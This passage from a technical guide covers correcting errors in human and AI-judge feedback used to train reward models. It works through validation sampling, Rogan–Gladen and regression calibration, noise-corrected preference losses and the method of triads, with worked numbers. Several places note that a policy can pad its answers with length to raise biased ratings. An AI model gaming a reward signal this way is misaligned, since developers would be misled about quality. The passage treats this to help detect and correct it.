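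A correction estimated on a benchmark may not carry over to a policy's answers, even if the annotators are equally noisy on both. Suppose their random error has a variance of 1. If the benchmark's answers range widely in quality, with a true reward variance of 4, the slope for correcting a rating is $4/(4+1) = 0.8$. A well-trained policy's answers are much more alike. If their true reward variance is 0.5, the slope is $0.5/1.5 = 0.33$. A policy answer rated 1.5 points above average is then probably 0.5 points better than average, but a developer who uses the benchmark's slope will infer 1.2. The same mismatch develops within a single project as the policy improves, so an internal sample goes out of date.

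**Known selection probabilities.** It is tempting to send experts the answers that annotators disagreed about or users complained about. These are interesting cases, but their average error is not the channel's average error. A simple random sample avoids the problem. A stratified sample, which draws separately from groups such as short and long answers, can avoid it too, as long as the developer records each answer's chance of selection $\pi_i$ and weights by its inverse:

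$$\hat b = \frac{\sum_i (M_i - T_i)/\pi_i}{\sum_i 1/\pi_i}$$

Suppose 9,000 answers are short, with a bias of 0.1, and 1,000 are long, with a bias of 0.9. The average bias is 0.18. An expert judges 200 of each. The unweighted average in the validation sample is 0.5, nearly three times too high. A short answer had a 1 in 45 chance of selection and a long one had a 1 in 5 chance. Weighting each answer by the inverse of its chance, 45 for short answers and 5 for long ones, gives the correct average of 0.18.

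Stratifying makes the estimate of the overall bias less precise. If the scores are equally noisy in both groups, the 400 answers give an estimate only as precise as about 244 randomly chosen ones would. But the developer learns the bias for long answers much more precisely than from a random sample of 400, which would contain only about 40 long answers. This is usually a good tradeoff, since biases often depend on a feature such as length.

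*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a large working system of this type at Pinterest. Every day it estimates what share of users' views went to content that broke a rule. The system samples more heavily from content that has many views or that another model considers risky, then reweights the results. The risk score affects only an item's chance of selection, not its label, and even items without a score have some chance of selection. Compared with sampling by views alone, this method raised the share of violating items in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11.

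In simulations by Dobi and colleagues, relying moderately on the risk score narrowed the confidence interval by 46 per cent. Relying on it very heavily made the interval 2.9 times as wide as the moderate setting did, because a few items that were unlikely to be selected then received enormous weights. They recommend relying on the score only as much as needed to find enough violations. They also draw the items for human checking with the same known probabilities, since a test set assembled for convenience can misstate the labeller's error rates.

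**Policies.** If the purpose is to compare policies, the validation sample needs answers from each of them. The National Cancer Institute describes how people in the intervention group of a diet trial tend to report eating closer to the study's target than they really do, which exaggerates the intervention's effect. A validation sample drawn only from the control group would miss this error. Likewise, a developer who validates ratings only on the old policy can't tell whether raters overrate the new one. Experts should not know which policy produced an answer, or they may introduce a similar error.

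The sample should also cover different dates if standards may drift. In *Measurement error in total energy intake*, Venables, Roberts and colleagues (2025) used data from 770 people in the British national diet survey who had both food diaries and doubly labelled water measurements. The participants had joined in 2008–2011 and 2013–2015, and the study was partly meant to find out whether the error had changed between rounds.

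**Annotators and experts.** Individual shifts do not average out over answers, only over people. Let annotators' personal shifts have a standard deviation of 0.3, and let the remaining variation bring the total variance of the differences to 1. With 400 answers from four annotators, the standard error of the channel's bias is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3^2}{4} + \frac{0.91}{400}} = 0.16.$$

With 100 annotators who contribute four answers each, the standard error is 0.056. The same applies to experts, who are usually few. If their shifts vary as much and only two experts supply all the reference judgements, that variation alone adds a standard error of 0.21, however many answers they read.

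A second expert judgement of the same answer lets you estimate the noise in the reference. For dietary studies, the National Cancer Institute recommends spacing such repeats far enough apart that their random errors are independent. For feedback, the repeat should come from a different expert, since the same one would probably repeat any personal bias. Repeats also improve the reference. In Freedman's pooled results, several dietary recalls correlated with true intake much better than one did.

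If the aim is to estimate the average bias, an expert's time is better spent judging new answers than repeating judgments. Suppose annotators and experts each contribute a random variance of 0.5. Judging 400 answers once gives a standard error of 0.05, while judging 200 answers twice gives $\sqrt{(0.5 + 0.25)/200} = 0.061$. A sensible compromise is to repeat the expert judgments on a small random part of the sample, enough to measure the experts' random error.

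### How many answers to validate

If the differences $M_i - T_i$ are independent and have a standard deviation $s$, the standard error of the estimated bias is $s/\sqrt{n}$. When $s = 1$, a standard error of 0.05 requires $(1/0.05)^2 = 400$ answers. The last column of the table gives the smallest bias that a conventional 5 per cent significance test would detect 80 per cent of the time.

| Answers with both measurements | Standard error | 95 per cent margin | Detectable bias |
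|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.20 | ±0.39 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 0.10 | ±0.20 | 0.28 |
| 400 | 0.05 | ±0.10 | 0.14 |
| 1,600 | 0.025 | ±0.05 | 0.07 |

In the opening example, 25 expert judgements gave a better estimate than 1,000 biased ratings, but they would not have been enough to detect the bias. With 25 validated answers, a measured bias of 0.3 has a confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.69, so the ratings could be unbiased or almost useless. A sample large enough to estimate a quantity with a good instrument may be too small to estimate the bias of a poor one.

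Annotators and experts should score the same answers. If they score separate random samples, differences in quality between the answers add to the noise. If the true reward has a variance of 1 and each group's errors have a variance of 0.5, each group would need to score three times as many answers for the same precision.

Choosing between two policies requires comparing their biases, which takes more data than estimating one bias. With 400 validated answers from each policy, the standard error of the difference between the two biases is 0.07. Reducing it to 0.05 takes 800 answers per policy, or 1,600 in total, which is four times as many as a single bias needs for the same standard error.

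Small samples are useful for finding large errors. The annotators described earlier picked the better answer 92 per cent of the time when it was longer and 38 per cent when it was shorter. With only 25 validated pairs in each group, this gap of 54 percentage points has a standard error of 11 points, so the developer would almost certainly notice it. The developer can reasonably start with a small sample, stratified by the features in the error profile, use it to find the largest biases and estimate the actual value of $s$, and then decide how many more answers to validate.

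### Rare errors and validated negatives

A few hundred answers are far too few when the event of interest is rare. Suppose a developer uses an AI judge to count how often a medical chatbot recommends a dangerous dose. Dobi and colleagues analyse the same problem for their own labeller, a language model that decides whether an image or video breaks a rule. If the true share of violations is $\theta$, the labeller catches a share $r$ of them, and it wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless items, then the measured share is

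$$\theta_{\text{measured}} = r\,\theta + f\,(1-\theta).$$

Suppose the true share of violations $\theta$ is 0.1 per cent, and the labeller flags a share $r$ of 90 per cent of violations and a share $f$ of 0.1 per cent of harmless items. Among a million items, 1,000 are violations, and the labeller finds 900 of them. It also flags 999 harmless items. The measured share is therefore 0.19 per cent, almost double the true share, although the labeller is right about 99.9 per cent of the harmless items. Missed violations matter much less here, because they lower the count by only 100, or 10 per cent of the violations.

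Solving the equation for $\theta$ gives a correction that epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests:

$$\theta = \frac{\theta_{\text{measured}} - f}{r - f}$$

The correction works only if the developer knows $f$ precisely, and learning $f$ takes many validated negatives, which are harmless items that a person has checked. A sample of 1,000 contains one false alarm on average. But 37 per cent of such samples contain none, and the developer then estimates the share of violations at 0.21 per cent. Another 18 per cent contain exactly two, and the corrected share is then slightly below zero. To estimate $f$ with a standard error of a fifth of its value, the developer needs about 25,000 validated negatives. By contrast, 100 validated violations are enough to estimate $r$ to within about 3 percentage points, and an error of that size changes the final estimate by only about 3 per cent.

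Stratifying the sample by the labeller's verdict can reduce this work. If experts check 400 randomly chosen flagged items, they will find about 47 per cent to be real violations, with a standard error of 2.5 points. This removes most of the inflation without a large sample of negatives, but it doesn't measure how many violations the labeller missed. In the example, the labeller missed 100 violations among 998,000 unflagged items, so a random sample of 1,000 unflagged items would contain at least one less than 10 per cent of the time. A developer who cares more about missed dangers than about the total count still has to check tens of thousands of unflagged items, or find a risk score that identifies the ones most likely to be violations.

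At these rates the reference also has to be extremely accurate. If experts wrongly confirm a false alarm on one in every 1,000 harmless items, their mistakes are as common as the real violations. Pinterest compares its labeller with the majority verdict of three people and with sets of items labelled by policy specialists. Dobi and colleagues note that even a majority of three people differs measurably from a single reviewer. Most of the labeller's false alarms were borderline items. Experts are also most likely to disagree on these, so they are the items where a second expert opinion is worth paying for.

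## Correct each channel before combining it

A validation sample shows how a channel's feedback relates to the reference. A developer can use that relation to correct the rest of the channel's feedback, most of which no expert will read. The developer corrects ratings with a fitted line, and comparisons with error rates because they are yes-or-no verdicts. Written critiques have to be turned into scores or labels before they can be corrected.

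### Regression calibration in three steps

Regression calibration replaces a flawed measurement with the expected true value given that measurement. *Issues in Implementing Regression Calibration Analyses* (Boe, Shaw and colleagues, 2022) cites a review that found it is the most common correction for error in an exposure (the explanatory variable in an epidemiological study). *Methods to account for uncertainties in exposure assessment* divides the method into three steps: fitting the calibration equation, using its estimates in place of the measurements, and adjusting the uncertainty to account for the first two steps.

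Suppose a rating $W$ depends on the true quality $X$ of an answer as follows:

$$W = 0.5 + 0.8X + e, \qquad \text{var}(e) = 0.36$$

True quality has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The ratings therefore have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of $0.8^2 + 0.36 = 1$.

**Fit.** In the validation sample, the developer regresses the expert scores on the ratings. The slope is the covariance of $X$ and $W$ divided by the variance of $W$, or $0.8/1$, which gives

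$$E[X \mid W] = 0.8\,(W - 0.5).$$

Substituting a rating of 2.5 gives an estimate of 1.6. Solving the rating equation for $X$ without the error term would give 2.5, which is too high an estimate because ratings of 2.5 go to a few superb answers and to many good ones that were overrated by chance.

**The combined estimate should account for uncertainty in the corrected ratings.** The true quality of answers rated 2.5 varies around 1.6 with a standard deviation of 0.6. The calibration equation is also uncertain, with a standard error of about 0.13 at 2.5 if the developer fitted it to 100 answers. Averaging over 1,000 answers with this rating would reduce the uncertainty from variation between answers to 0.02, but the uncertainty from the equation would stay at 0.13 because the same equation corrects every answer.

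Ordinary regression software does not account for the second source. Boe and colleagues simulated 1,000 studies of 2,500 people, 250 of whom also had a reference measurement. The software's 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true value 91.5 per cent of the time. A bootstrap raised this to 95.4 per cent. It resamples the validated and unvalidated cases with replacement and repeats the whole analysis, including calibration, on each new sample, a thousand times or more.

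### The best estimate is the wrong training target

The estimate of 1.6 is suitable when quality is used to explain something else, such as whether a customer complains again. Its remaining error is Berkson error, which causes no bias in a linear regression when it is in an explanatory variable but does when it is in the outcome. A rating used to train a reward model is an outcome, so this error would cause bias there.

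Suppose a feature of an answer raises its true quality by 1 unit. A model trained on the raw ratings will estimate the effect as 0.8. A model trained on the calibrated estimates will estimate it as $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$, so calibration increases the error. For errors in an outcome, the software package *mecor* (Nab, van Smeden and colleagues, 2021) instead reverses the distortion. The training target becomes $(W - 0.5)/0.8$, and the model recovers the full effect of 1. For the answer rated 2.5, the best training target is therefore 2.5, even though the best estimate of its quality is 1.6.

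The training target also carries over to a new policy better than the calibrated estimate does, because only the calibrated estimate depends on how much the answers vary in quality. *Transportability of Regression Calibration with External Validation Studies for Measurement Error Correction* (2026) derives conditions under which a calibration equation from one study is valid in another.

But the training target requires a better reference. To find the 0.5 and the 0.8, the developer has to regress ratings on expert scores, so noise in the expert scores now shrinks the estimated slope. If that noise has a variance of 0.5, the estimated slope is $0.8/1.5 = 0.53$ instead of 0.8. A developer who has repeated expert judgements can correct for this.

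Combining channels also requires some care. Suppose two channels follow the same equation with independent errors, and both give an answer 2.5. Averaging the two calibrated estimates gives 1.6, as if the second channel had added nothing. Each estimate has already been pulled towards the average answer, and one pull is enough. The developer should combine the two values of 2.5, each with an error variance of $0.36/0.64 = 0.5625$, and then shrink the result once:

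$$\frac{2 \times 2.5/0.5625}{1 + 2/0.5625} = 1.95$$

### What answer length adds

A covariate is a further variable in the calibration equation. Suppose part of the rating error is a liking for length. Let $L$ be length in standard deviations from the average, and let

$$W = 0.5 + 0.8X + 0.3L + e, \qquad \text{var}(e) = 0.27.$$

If long answers are no better on average than short ones, the total error variance is still 0.36, and a calibration that ignores length still converts every rating of 2.5 to 1.6. A calibration that includes length converts it to 1.49 for an answer one standard deviation longer than average and to 2.02 for an answer one standard deviation shorter.

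If long answers really are better, with a correlation of 0.5 between length and quality, and the annotators are as biased as before, the two estimates become 1.54 and 1.66. The correction for length almost disappears because the extra credit annotators give long answers happens to match what length predicts about quality. A small length coefficient in a calibration equation is therefore not evidence that annotators are unbiased.

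This matters for optimisation because a policy can raise the rating by 0.3 and the calibrated estimate by 0.18 if it pads an answer by one standard deviation of length without improving it. The padding does not change the training target $(W - 0.5 - 0.3L)/0.8$.

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) calibrates AI judges' scores using answer length. It fits a flexible regression of trusted labels on the judge's score and the answer's length, ranks the answers by the regression's predictions, and then fits a curve from rank to label that never falls. Including length made the rankings more accurate. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) also uses a rising curve to calibrate each AI judge's scores to human ratings before combining the judges.

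### When regression calibration fails

**Mismatched covariates.** A covariate such as length usually has to be in both the calibration equation and the later analysis, or in neither. Boe and colleagues simulated both kinds of mismatch. With no correction, the estimated effect was 50 per cent too small. Leaving a relevant covariate out of the calibration made it 10 per cent too small. Leaving the covariate out of the later analysis made it 125 per cent too large, worse than not correcting at all. So a developer cannot use one column of corrected ratings for every purpose.

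Sometimes the rule conflicts with the purpose of the analysis. Boe and colleagues studied energy intake and metabolic disease, where body mass helps to predict what people really eat but is probably also a result of it. They estimated that a 20 per cent increase in energy intake multiplied the odds of disease by 0.85 with body mass in the disease model and by 3.76 without it. A method designed for this conflict gave 1.52. The length of a chatbot conversation could cause the same problem. It may help to predict answer quality, but good answers may also please customers by shortening the conversation.

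**Differential error.** Keogh and White stress that regression calibration relies on non-differential error. The earlier example violates this assumption because raters scored the old policy correctly at 7.0 but inflated the new one from 7.2 to 7.56. If a developer pools the validation data and subtracts the average error of 0.18 from both scores, the new policy still leads by 0.56 instead of the true 0.2. Nab and colleagues estimate a separate intercept and slope for each group. Here the new policy's slope is 1.05, and $7.56/1.05$ gives the correct score of 7.2.

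*Sampling Strategies for Internal Validation Samples for Exposure Measurement–Error Correction* reports a case in which a standard correction made an estimate much worse. Researchers studied the association between fat around the organs and insulin resistance, using waist circumference as a cheap measure of the fat. The association was 27 per cent when the fat was measured properly, 30 per cent with uncorrected waist circumference, and 67 per cent after standard regression calibration. A likely explanation is that waist circumference is related to insulin resistance independently of the fat it stands for, which makes its error differential. A simple analysis of a random validation sample alone gave 26 per cent, so it is worth running that analysis as a check before trusting a correction.

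Calibrated estimates vary less than true quality, so they are misleading when an analysis is strongly nonlinear in quality, such as one that counts extreme answers. If quality is normally distributed, 2.3 per cent of answers in the first example are truly above 2, but only 0.6 per cent have a calibrated estimate above 2. The training targets vary too much, and 5.5 per cent of them are above 2. Boe and colleagues' rule is to calibrate the quantity that the analysis will use, which here is the probability that quality exceeds 2. This probability is 25 per cent for an answer rated 2.5, and averaging it over all the ratings gives the correct 2.3 per cent.

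In logistic regression, the correction is only approximate. Boe and colleagues expect the remaining bias to be small if the effect is modest, the measurement error is small or the outcome is rare. Very noisy measurements cause problems even in linear models. In the simulations in *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation*, the method was generally unbiased when true differences accounted for more than a fifth of the variance in the measurements, but it became unstable below that.

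### Comparisons as misclassified labels

A comparison has no scale to stretch or shift, but it can name the wrong winner. Suppose annotators compare answers from model A with answers from model B. When A's answer is better according to the reference, they recognise this 90 per cent of the time. When B's is better, they recognise it 70 per cent of the time and choose A in the other 30 per cent. If A is really better in a share $\theta$ of the pairs, the share of verdicts for A is

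$$p = 0.9\,\theta + 0.3\,(1 - \theta) = 0.3 + 0.6\,\theta.$$

An observed preference of 62 per cent for A therefore means that A is better in $(0.62 - 0.3)/0.6 = 53$ per cent of the pairs. Writing $q_A$ and $q_B$ for the two recognition rates gives the general form:

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_B - 1}{q_A + q_B - 1}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, named after the two epidemiologists who published it in 1978. The earlier example used it to count dangerous doses, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way for AI judges. If annotators can also declare a tie, the two rates become a matrix of probabilities that the analyst has to invert. *Validation Study Methods for Estimating Odds Ratio* traces this method to 1977.

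The correction needs both rates. A developer who knew only that annotators were right about 80 per cent of the time might use 0.8 for each, which would give a corrected share of $(0.62 - 0.2)/0.6 = 70$ per cent and move A's share up when it should have gone down. Treating errors as symmetric exaggerates the lead of whichever side is ahead, even when bias put it ahead.

The corrected figure is also much less certain than the raw one. With 1,000 comparisons, the raw 62 per cent has a confidence interval of 59 to 65. If the developer estimated each recognition rate from 100 validated pairs, the corrected 53 per cent has an interval of 43 to 63, so either model could be better. More than half of the corrected figure's variance comes from estimating the recognition rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes dividing the validation labels between the two rates to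 make the interval as short as possible. In this example, the next labels should go to pairs in which B is better.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small. If annotators recognised a better A 60 per cent of the time and a better B 50 per cent of the time, the denominator would be 0.1, and an error of one percentage point in $p$ would change the result by ten. Reusing the rates for another model assumes that annotators make the same errors on its answers.

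Correction can fail when there is too little data, as two audits of AI systems show. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checked whether language models recommend items that are really in a catalogue. In its film catalogue, one error rate was estimated from only three labelled items, and three of the four corrected shares were negative. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an AI judge checked the work of AI agents that handle transactions. It flagged nothing in one batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects, and the formula cannot recover defects from a count of zero, whatever the judge's error rates.

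Correcting a figure adds uncertainty, so it is not always worth doing. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues normally report the raw share of rule-breaking content. They correct it when the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured share, or when the labeller's bias approaches the smallest change they need to detect.

### The same correction inside a preference loss

The Rogan–Gladen correction fixes a percentage, but a reward learner needs a correction for each comparison. Reward learners fit comparisons by minimising a loss, which is large when the model gives the reported verdict a low probability. Let $\ell_A$ be the loss if the label is "A is better" and $\ell_B$ the loss if it is "B is better". With the recognition rates above, the corrected losses are

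$$\tilde\ell_A = \frac{0.7\,\ell_A - 0.1\,\ell_B}{0.6}, \qquad \tilde\ell_B = \frac{0.9\,\ell_B - 0.3\,\ell_A}{0.6}.$$

When A is better, annotators report A 90 per cent of the time, so the average loss is $0.9\,\tilde\ell_A + 0.1\,\tilde\ell_B$, which equals $\ell_A$. When B is better, the average is $\ell_B$. The learner's average loss is therefore the same as it would be with perfect labels. A verdict for B counts for more than a verdict for A because annotators rarely choose B unless it is better.

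If 62 per cent of the verdicts on the same two answers favour A, the corrected losses average $0.53\,\ell_A + 0.47\,\ell_B$, which matches the Rogan–Gladen result. The inferred reward difference is 0.13, compared with 0.49 without the correction.

Because of the minus signs, a flexible model can lower $\tilde\ell_B$ without limit by pushing its predicted probability that B is better ever closer to 1, so it may memorise individual verdicts. An alternative that cannot fall below zero is the ordinary loss with the predicted probability of a verdict for A changed to $0.3 + 0.6\,\sigma(d)$, where $d$ is the reward difference.

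Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, compared the two versions on labels for single answers, such as a like or a dislike, with artificial errors whose rates varied from answer to answer. They estimated the rates using a small trusted subset, 5 per cent of the training data. On one dataset, the model with the corrected loss explained 34 per cent of the variation in the true labels, compared with 23 per cent for the model with changed probabilities. When the corrected loss used one error rate for all answers and both directions of error, the model explained only 10 per cent. Without any correction, the model did worse than always predicting the average. They leave comparisons between answers to future work.

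*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) provides some evidence that correction helps with comparisons. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It treats an answer as more rewarding the more its probability has risen since the start of training. Luo and colleagues reversed 30 per cent of the labels at random and trained models on the result. They then used a reward model to judge each one against a model trained by DPO on the original labels. The model trained by plain DPO on the reversed labels won 34.5 per cent of the time, and one trained with a loss corrected using the true error rate won 40.0 per cent. The correction helped but was far from fully repairing the damage. Random reversals are symmetric, so the experiment did not test separate error rates for the two directions.

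### Turning critiques into scores

Before correcting written critiques, a developer has to decide what to measure, such as whether a critique reports an invented source, and have a person or a language model code each critique for it. The coding adds its own errors to the critic's.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured the errors of such a coder, a classifier that decided whether two comments from reviews of scientific papers made a similar point. On a hand-labelled set, the classifier recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 different ones. The study then applied the Rogan–Gladen correction to 65,704 pairs. If the classifier marks 10 per cent of pairs as similar, the corrected share is 8 per cent. If it marks 4 per cent, the corrected share is 1 per cent, but that figure is doubtful because the false-alarm rate was estimated from just three mistakes.

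The study calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole papers instead of single pairs, since comments on the same paper are not independent. It also redrew the classifier's error rates each time. A developer with many critiques from each critic should likewise resample whole critics instead of individual critiques.

Correcting for the coder's errors recovers what the critics wrote, which may still be wrong. Suppose 20 per cent of answers contain an invented source. Critics complain of one in 60 per cent of those answers and, mistakenly, in 2 per cent of the others. The coder recognises 87 per cent of these complaints and wrongly marks 3 per cent of the remaining critiques, so it marks 14.4 per cent of all critiques. Correcting for the coder's errors gives 13.6 per cent, the share of critiques that complain of an invented source. This is still below 20 per cent because the critics missed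 many of the invented sources.

To reach 20 per cent, the developer needs the error rates of the whole chain, from the answer to the code. To measure them, experts have to check the sources in a sample of answers, including answers that drew no complaint. In the example, the chain flags 53.4 per cent of the answers that contain an invented source and 4.7 per cent of the others, and correcting for these rates gives 20 per cent. The coder's errors should not depend on the answer, so it is safer to show the coder only the critique, since a coder that can see the answer may judge that instead. For a graded score, such as how serious a fault the critic describes, the developer can correct the same chain with regression calibration, using the expert's judgement of the fault as the reference and the coded score as $W$.

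### Can the feedback correct itself?

Pan and colleagues note that error rates are generally impossible to identify from noisy labels alone. For example, the 62 per cent for model A fits a true share of 53 per cent if the annotators are lopsided as above, 70 per cent if they are right 80 per cent of the time in both directions, and 62 per cent if they make no errors. Without expert labels, a method has to choose among the three by assuming something about the errors.

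*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) adapts DPO by estimating the chance that each comparison was reversed, using features such as the average length of the two answers and the absolute difference between their lengths. These length features stay the same when the answers swap places, so they can represent annotators who make more mistakes on long answers, but not annotators who favour the longer one.

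**Reliability-weighted DPO**, the October 2026 method of Luo and colleagues, assumes that most labels are right and looks for the ones that don't fit. Each comparison gets an unknown weight $w$ between 0 and 1. If $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the reported verdict, the method replaces it with

$$w\,p + (1 - w)(1 - p).$$

A comparison with weight $w = 1$ counts as usual, at 0.5 it has no influence, and at 0 it is treated as reversed. The method first trains with ordinary DPO, then lowers the weights of comparisons that the model strongly contradicts, retrains with the new weights, and repeats. A penalty for low weights keeps most of them at exactly 1.

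Luo and colleagues tested it in simulations where the true reward was a weighted sum of features. The table shows the angle between the learned and true weights, which is zero when the learned weights are in the right proportions.

| Reversed labels | Plain DPO | Reliability-weighted DPO | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 10–40% | 22° | 22° | 9° |
| Linked to an irrelevant feature, 10–40% | 34° | 32° | 9° |
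| Only on easy pairs, 5–10% | 9° | 5° | 4° |

The method flagged 95 per cent of isolated mistakes about easy pairs and less than 1 per cent of the correct labels. But when the reversals followed an irrelevant feature, the closest case to a shared bias, it removed hardly any of the error in the direction of the weights. It reduced a broader measure of error, which also includes the overall size of the weights, from 0.67 to 0.53.

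Luo and colleagues explain that it can fail when a minority of wrong labels follows a consistent pattern, because these labels can pull the first DPO fit towards the wrong reward, and the later rounds stay near it. In the earlier example of the correct short answer, very consistent annotators chose the worse long answer 99 per cent of the time. The first fit would learn that the long answer is better, and the correct 1 per cent of labels would then look like mistakes.

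In their experiment with a language model, Luo and colleagues reversed 10 to 30 per cent of nearly 20,000 comparisons at random. Their method won 53 to 55 per cent of the time against DPO trained on the original labels, and its win rate did not decline as the errors increased. It also won 53 per cent of the time when they reversed nothing, so finding the reversed labels cannot fully explain its advantage. The method flagged only about 30 per cent of the reversed labels, along with 11 to 13 per cent of the others. This is good evidence that the method is robust to random errors, but the experiment did not test reversals with a common direction.

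**A separate β for every comparison** is the approach that Horter and colleagues published in May 2026. An AI judge estimates the probability $D_i$ that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias, and the method sets

$$\beta_i = \sigma\big(k\,(\tau - D_i)\big).$$

The threshold $\tau$ is the level of suspicion beyond which $\beta_i$ falls, and $k$ determines how sharply it falls. Horter and colleagues used questions designed to trigger known biases, such as the gambler's fallacy, and paired each correct answer with a typical biased one. They simulated annotators who preferred the biased answer three times out of four.

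Before any training on the feedback, a language model correctly answered 42 per cent of a set of about 29,000 questions. Training with $\beta = 1$ lowered this to 2 per cent, while training with a separate $\beta$ for every comparison raised it to 68 per cent. Other fixed values and random values did no better than $\beta = 1$. When annotators preferred the biased answer five times out of six, the model trained with separate values still reached 54 per cent.

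Varying $\beta_i$ can correct a preference for length, although no single $\beta$ can, because $\beta_i$ depends on which answer won. With three biased verdicts for every correct one, the correct answer comes out ahead if its verdict has a $\beta$ more than three times that of each biased verdict.

So the method can correct a shared directional bias, but it relies on the judge to identify the direction. Accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 types of bias that the judge recognised more than 85 per cent of the time, but by at most 1 point for the four types on which it was close to guessing. The method also needs reference data. Horter and colleagues used 20 labelled examples of each bias to detect where the judge had the direction backwards, and chose $k$ and $\tau$ using questions with known answers.

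These were textbook biases, which probably appear many times in a language model's training data. A bias toward long or flattering answers is harder to detect, because a judge that shares it would not flag the longer answer's win as suspicious and would give that verdict a high $\beta$.

A developer can also assume the direction of the bias. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) adjusts the scores of finished reward models for length. It tested 33 models on a benchmark of answer pairs, and nearly all of them became better at picking the preferred answer. Even a simple length penalty helped noticeably. But this kind of correction relies on the assumption that length has no value of its own. In the rating example where length and quality have a correlation of 0.5, ratings rise by 0.7 for each standard deviation of length. Only 0.3 of that comes from the annotators' bias, so removing the whole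 association would mostly remove real quality.

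## Allow for errors that channels share

Correcting each channel separately removes only the errors that the developer has measured. Some of the remaining errors may affect several channels, which then agree partly because of those errors. The joint inference of Baur and colleagues does not account for this, since it treats the channels as independent given the reward. To allow for shared errors, a developer has to find out how large they are. The easiest evidence to get is the agreement between channels. Medical researchers have long used this kind of agreement to estimate the accuracy of imperfect measurements.

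### Accuracy from agreement alone

If two channels have unrelated errors but rank many answers similarly, both must partly reflect the true reward. A latent-variable model bases estimates on this reasoning by treating several observed measurements as dependent on one or more unobserved quantities, such as the true reward.

The simplest version for numerical scores is the method of triads, which nutrition researchers use to compare three measures of diet. *Validity of the Diet Quality Questionnaire Compared with Observed Intake*, a study of Rwandan adults, applied it to a questionnaire, a 24-hour recall and records of observed intake. Applying it to feedback requires three channels that score the same answers. Ratings are already scores, and the Bradley–Terry model converts comparisons into scores. For demonstrations, the developer can train a reward model on them alone and use it to score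 the answers, but the model's training errors then count as part of the channel's error.

Rescale every set of scores, and the true reward $R$, to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Channel $i$ then follows

$$M_i = \rho_i R + e_i,$$

where $\rho_i$ is the correlation between the channel and the true reward. This is the channel's accuracy. If the errors $e_i$ are independent of the reward and of each other, only $R$ connects the channels, so the correlation between any two of them is the product of their accuracies:

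$$r_{12} = \rho_1\rho_2, \qquad r_{13} = \rho_1\rho_3, \qquad r_{23} = \rho_2\rho_3$$

Multiplying $r_{12}$ by $r_{13}$ and dividing by $r_{23}$ leaves $\rho_1^2$, so

$$\rho_1 = \sqrt{\frac{r_{12}\,r_{13}}{r_{23}}}.$$

Suppose the correlation is 0.48 between ratings and comparisons, 0.30 between ratings and demonstrations, and 0.40 between comparisons and demonstrations. The accuracy of the ratings is then $\sqrt{0.48 \times 0.30 / 0.40} = 0.6$. The same calculation gives 0.8 for comparisons and 0.5 for demonstrations, so the developer can estimate all three accuracies without expert judgements.

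Even when its assumptions hold, the method measures only how well a channel's scores correlate with the true reward. Adding 0.3 to every score doesn't change that correlation, so the developer still needs a reference to detect a constant shift.

### How a shared error distorts the estimates

Now suppose annotators like long answers both when they rate and when they compare. The true accuracies are still 0.6, 0.8 and 0.5, but the errors in ratings and comparisons have a correlation of one third. The errors have standard deviations of $\sqrt{1 - 0.6^2} = 0.8$ for ratings and 0.6 for comparisons, so their correlation adds $0.8 \times 0.6 / 3 = 0.16$ to the correlation between the two channels, raising it from 0.48 to 0.64. The other correlations stay the same.

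The table shows the effect on the estimated accuracies and on the weights a developer would choose to predict the true reward from the three sets of scores.

| Channel | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy | Best weight | Weight based on the estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 0.60 | 0.69 | 14% | 16% |
| Comparisons | 0.80 | 0.92 | 65% | 77% |
| Demonstrations | 0.50 | 0.43 | 21% | 7% |

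Because ratings and comparisons share a bias, the method of triads makes them look better and demonstrations look worse. If all the errors were independent, demonstrations would deserve 17 per cent of the weight. The shared error should raise this to 21 per cent, because ratings and comparisons partly duplicate each other, but the method of triads lowers it to 7 per cent.

In this example, the wrong weights only slightly reduce the combined score's correlation with the true reward, from the 0.83 that the best weights would achieve to 0.82. The false confidence is more serious, since the developer would calculate a correlation of 0.94. A developer who believes that figure has little reason to pay for expert judgements or to watch for a policy that pads its answers.

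The method sometimes produces an impossible estimate, which can be a warning that channels share errors. If the correlation between ratings and comparisons were 0.80, the estimated accuracy of comparisons would be 1.03, but accuracy here is a correlation and can't exceed 1. Statisticians call this a Heywood case. In this example, it occurs only when the errors of ratings and comparisons have a correlation above 0.56, so a moderate shared bias wouldn't produce one. A small sample can also produce one by chance.

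*Validation of a Semi-Quantitative Food-Frequency Questionnaire for Dutch Pregnant Women* gives a real example of this. For vitamin B12, the questionnaire's estimated accuracy was 1.10, which the researchers set to 1. For folate, the questionnaire's correlation with the level in red blood cells was only 0.09, but the method of triads estimated its accuracy at 0.86, with a confidence interval from 0.18 to 1.

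Some nutrition researchers therefore report a range, according to *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error*. They take the triads estimate as the upper limit, because errors shared by the questionnaire and the recall inflate it. The lower limit is the questionnaire's correlation with a biomarker. If the questionnaire's errors are unrelated to the biomarker's, this correlation is the product of their two accuracies, so it can't exceed either one. In the feedback example, the range for comparisons would run from 0.40 to 0.92, which includes the true value of 0.8 but is too wide to set a weight. For folate in the Dutch study, the range runs from 0.09 to 0.86.

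### Different explanations of the same agreement

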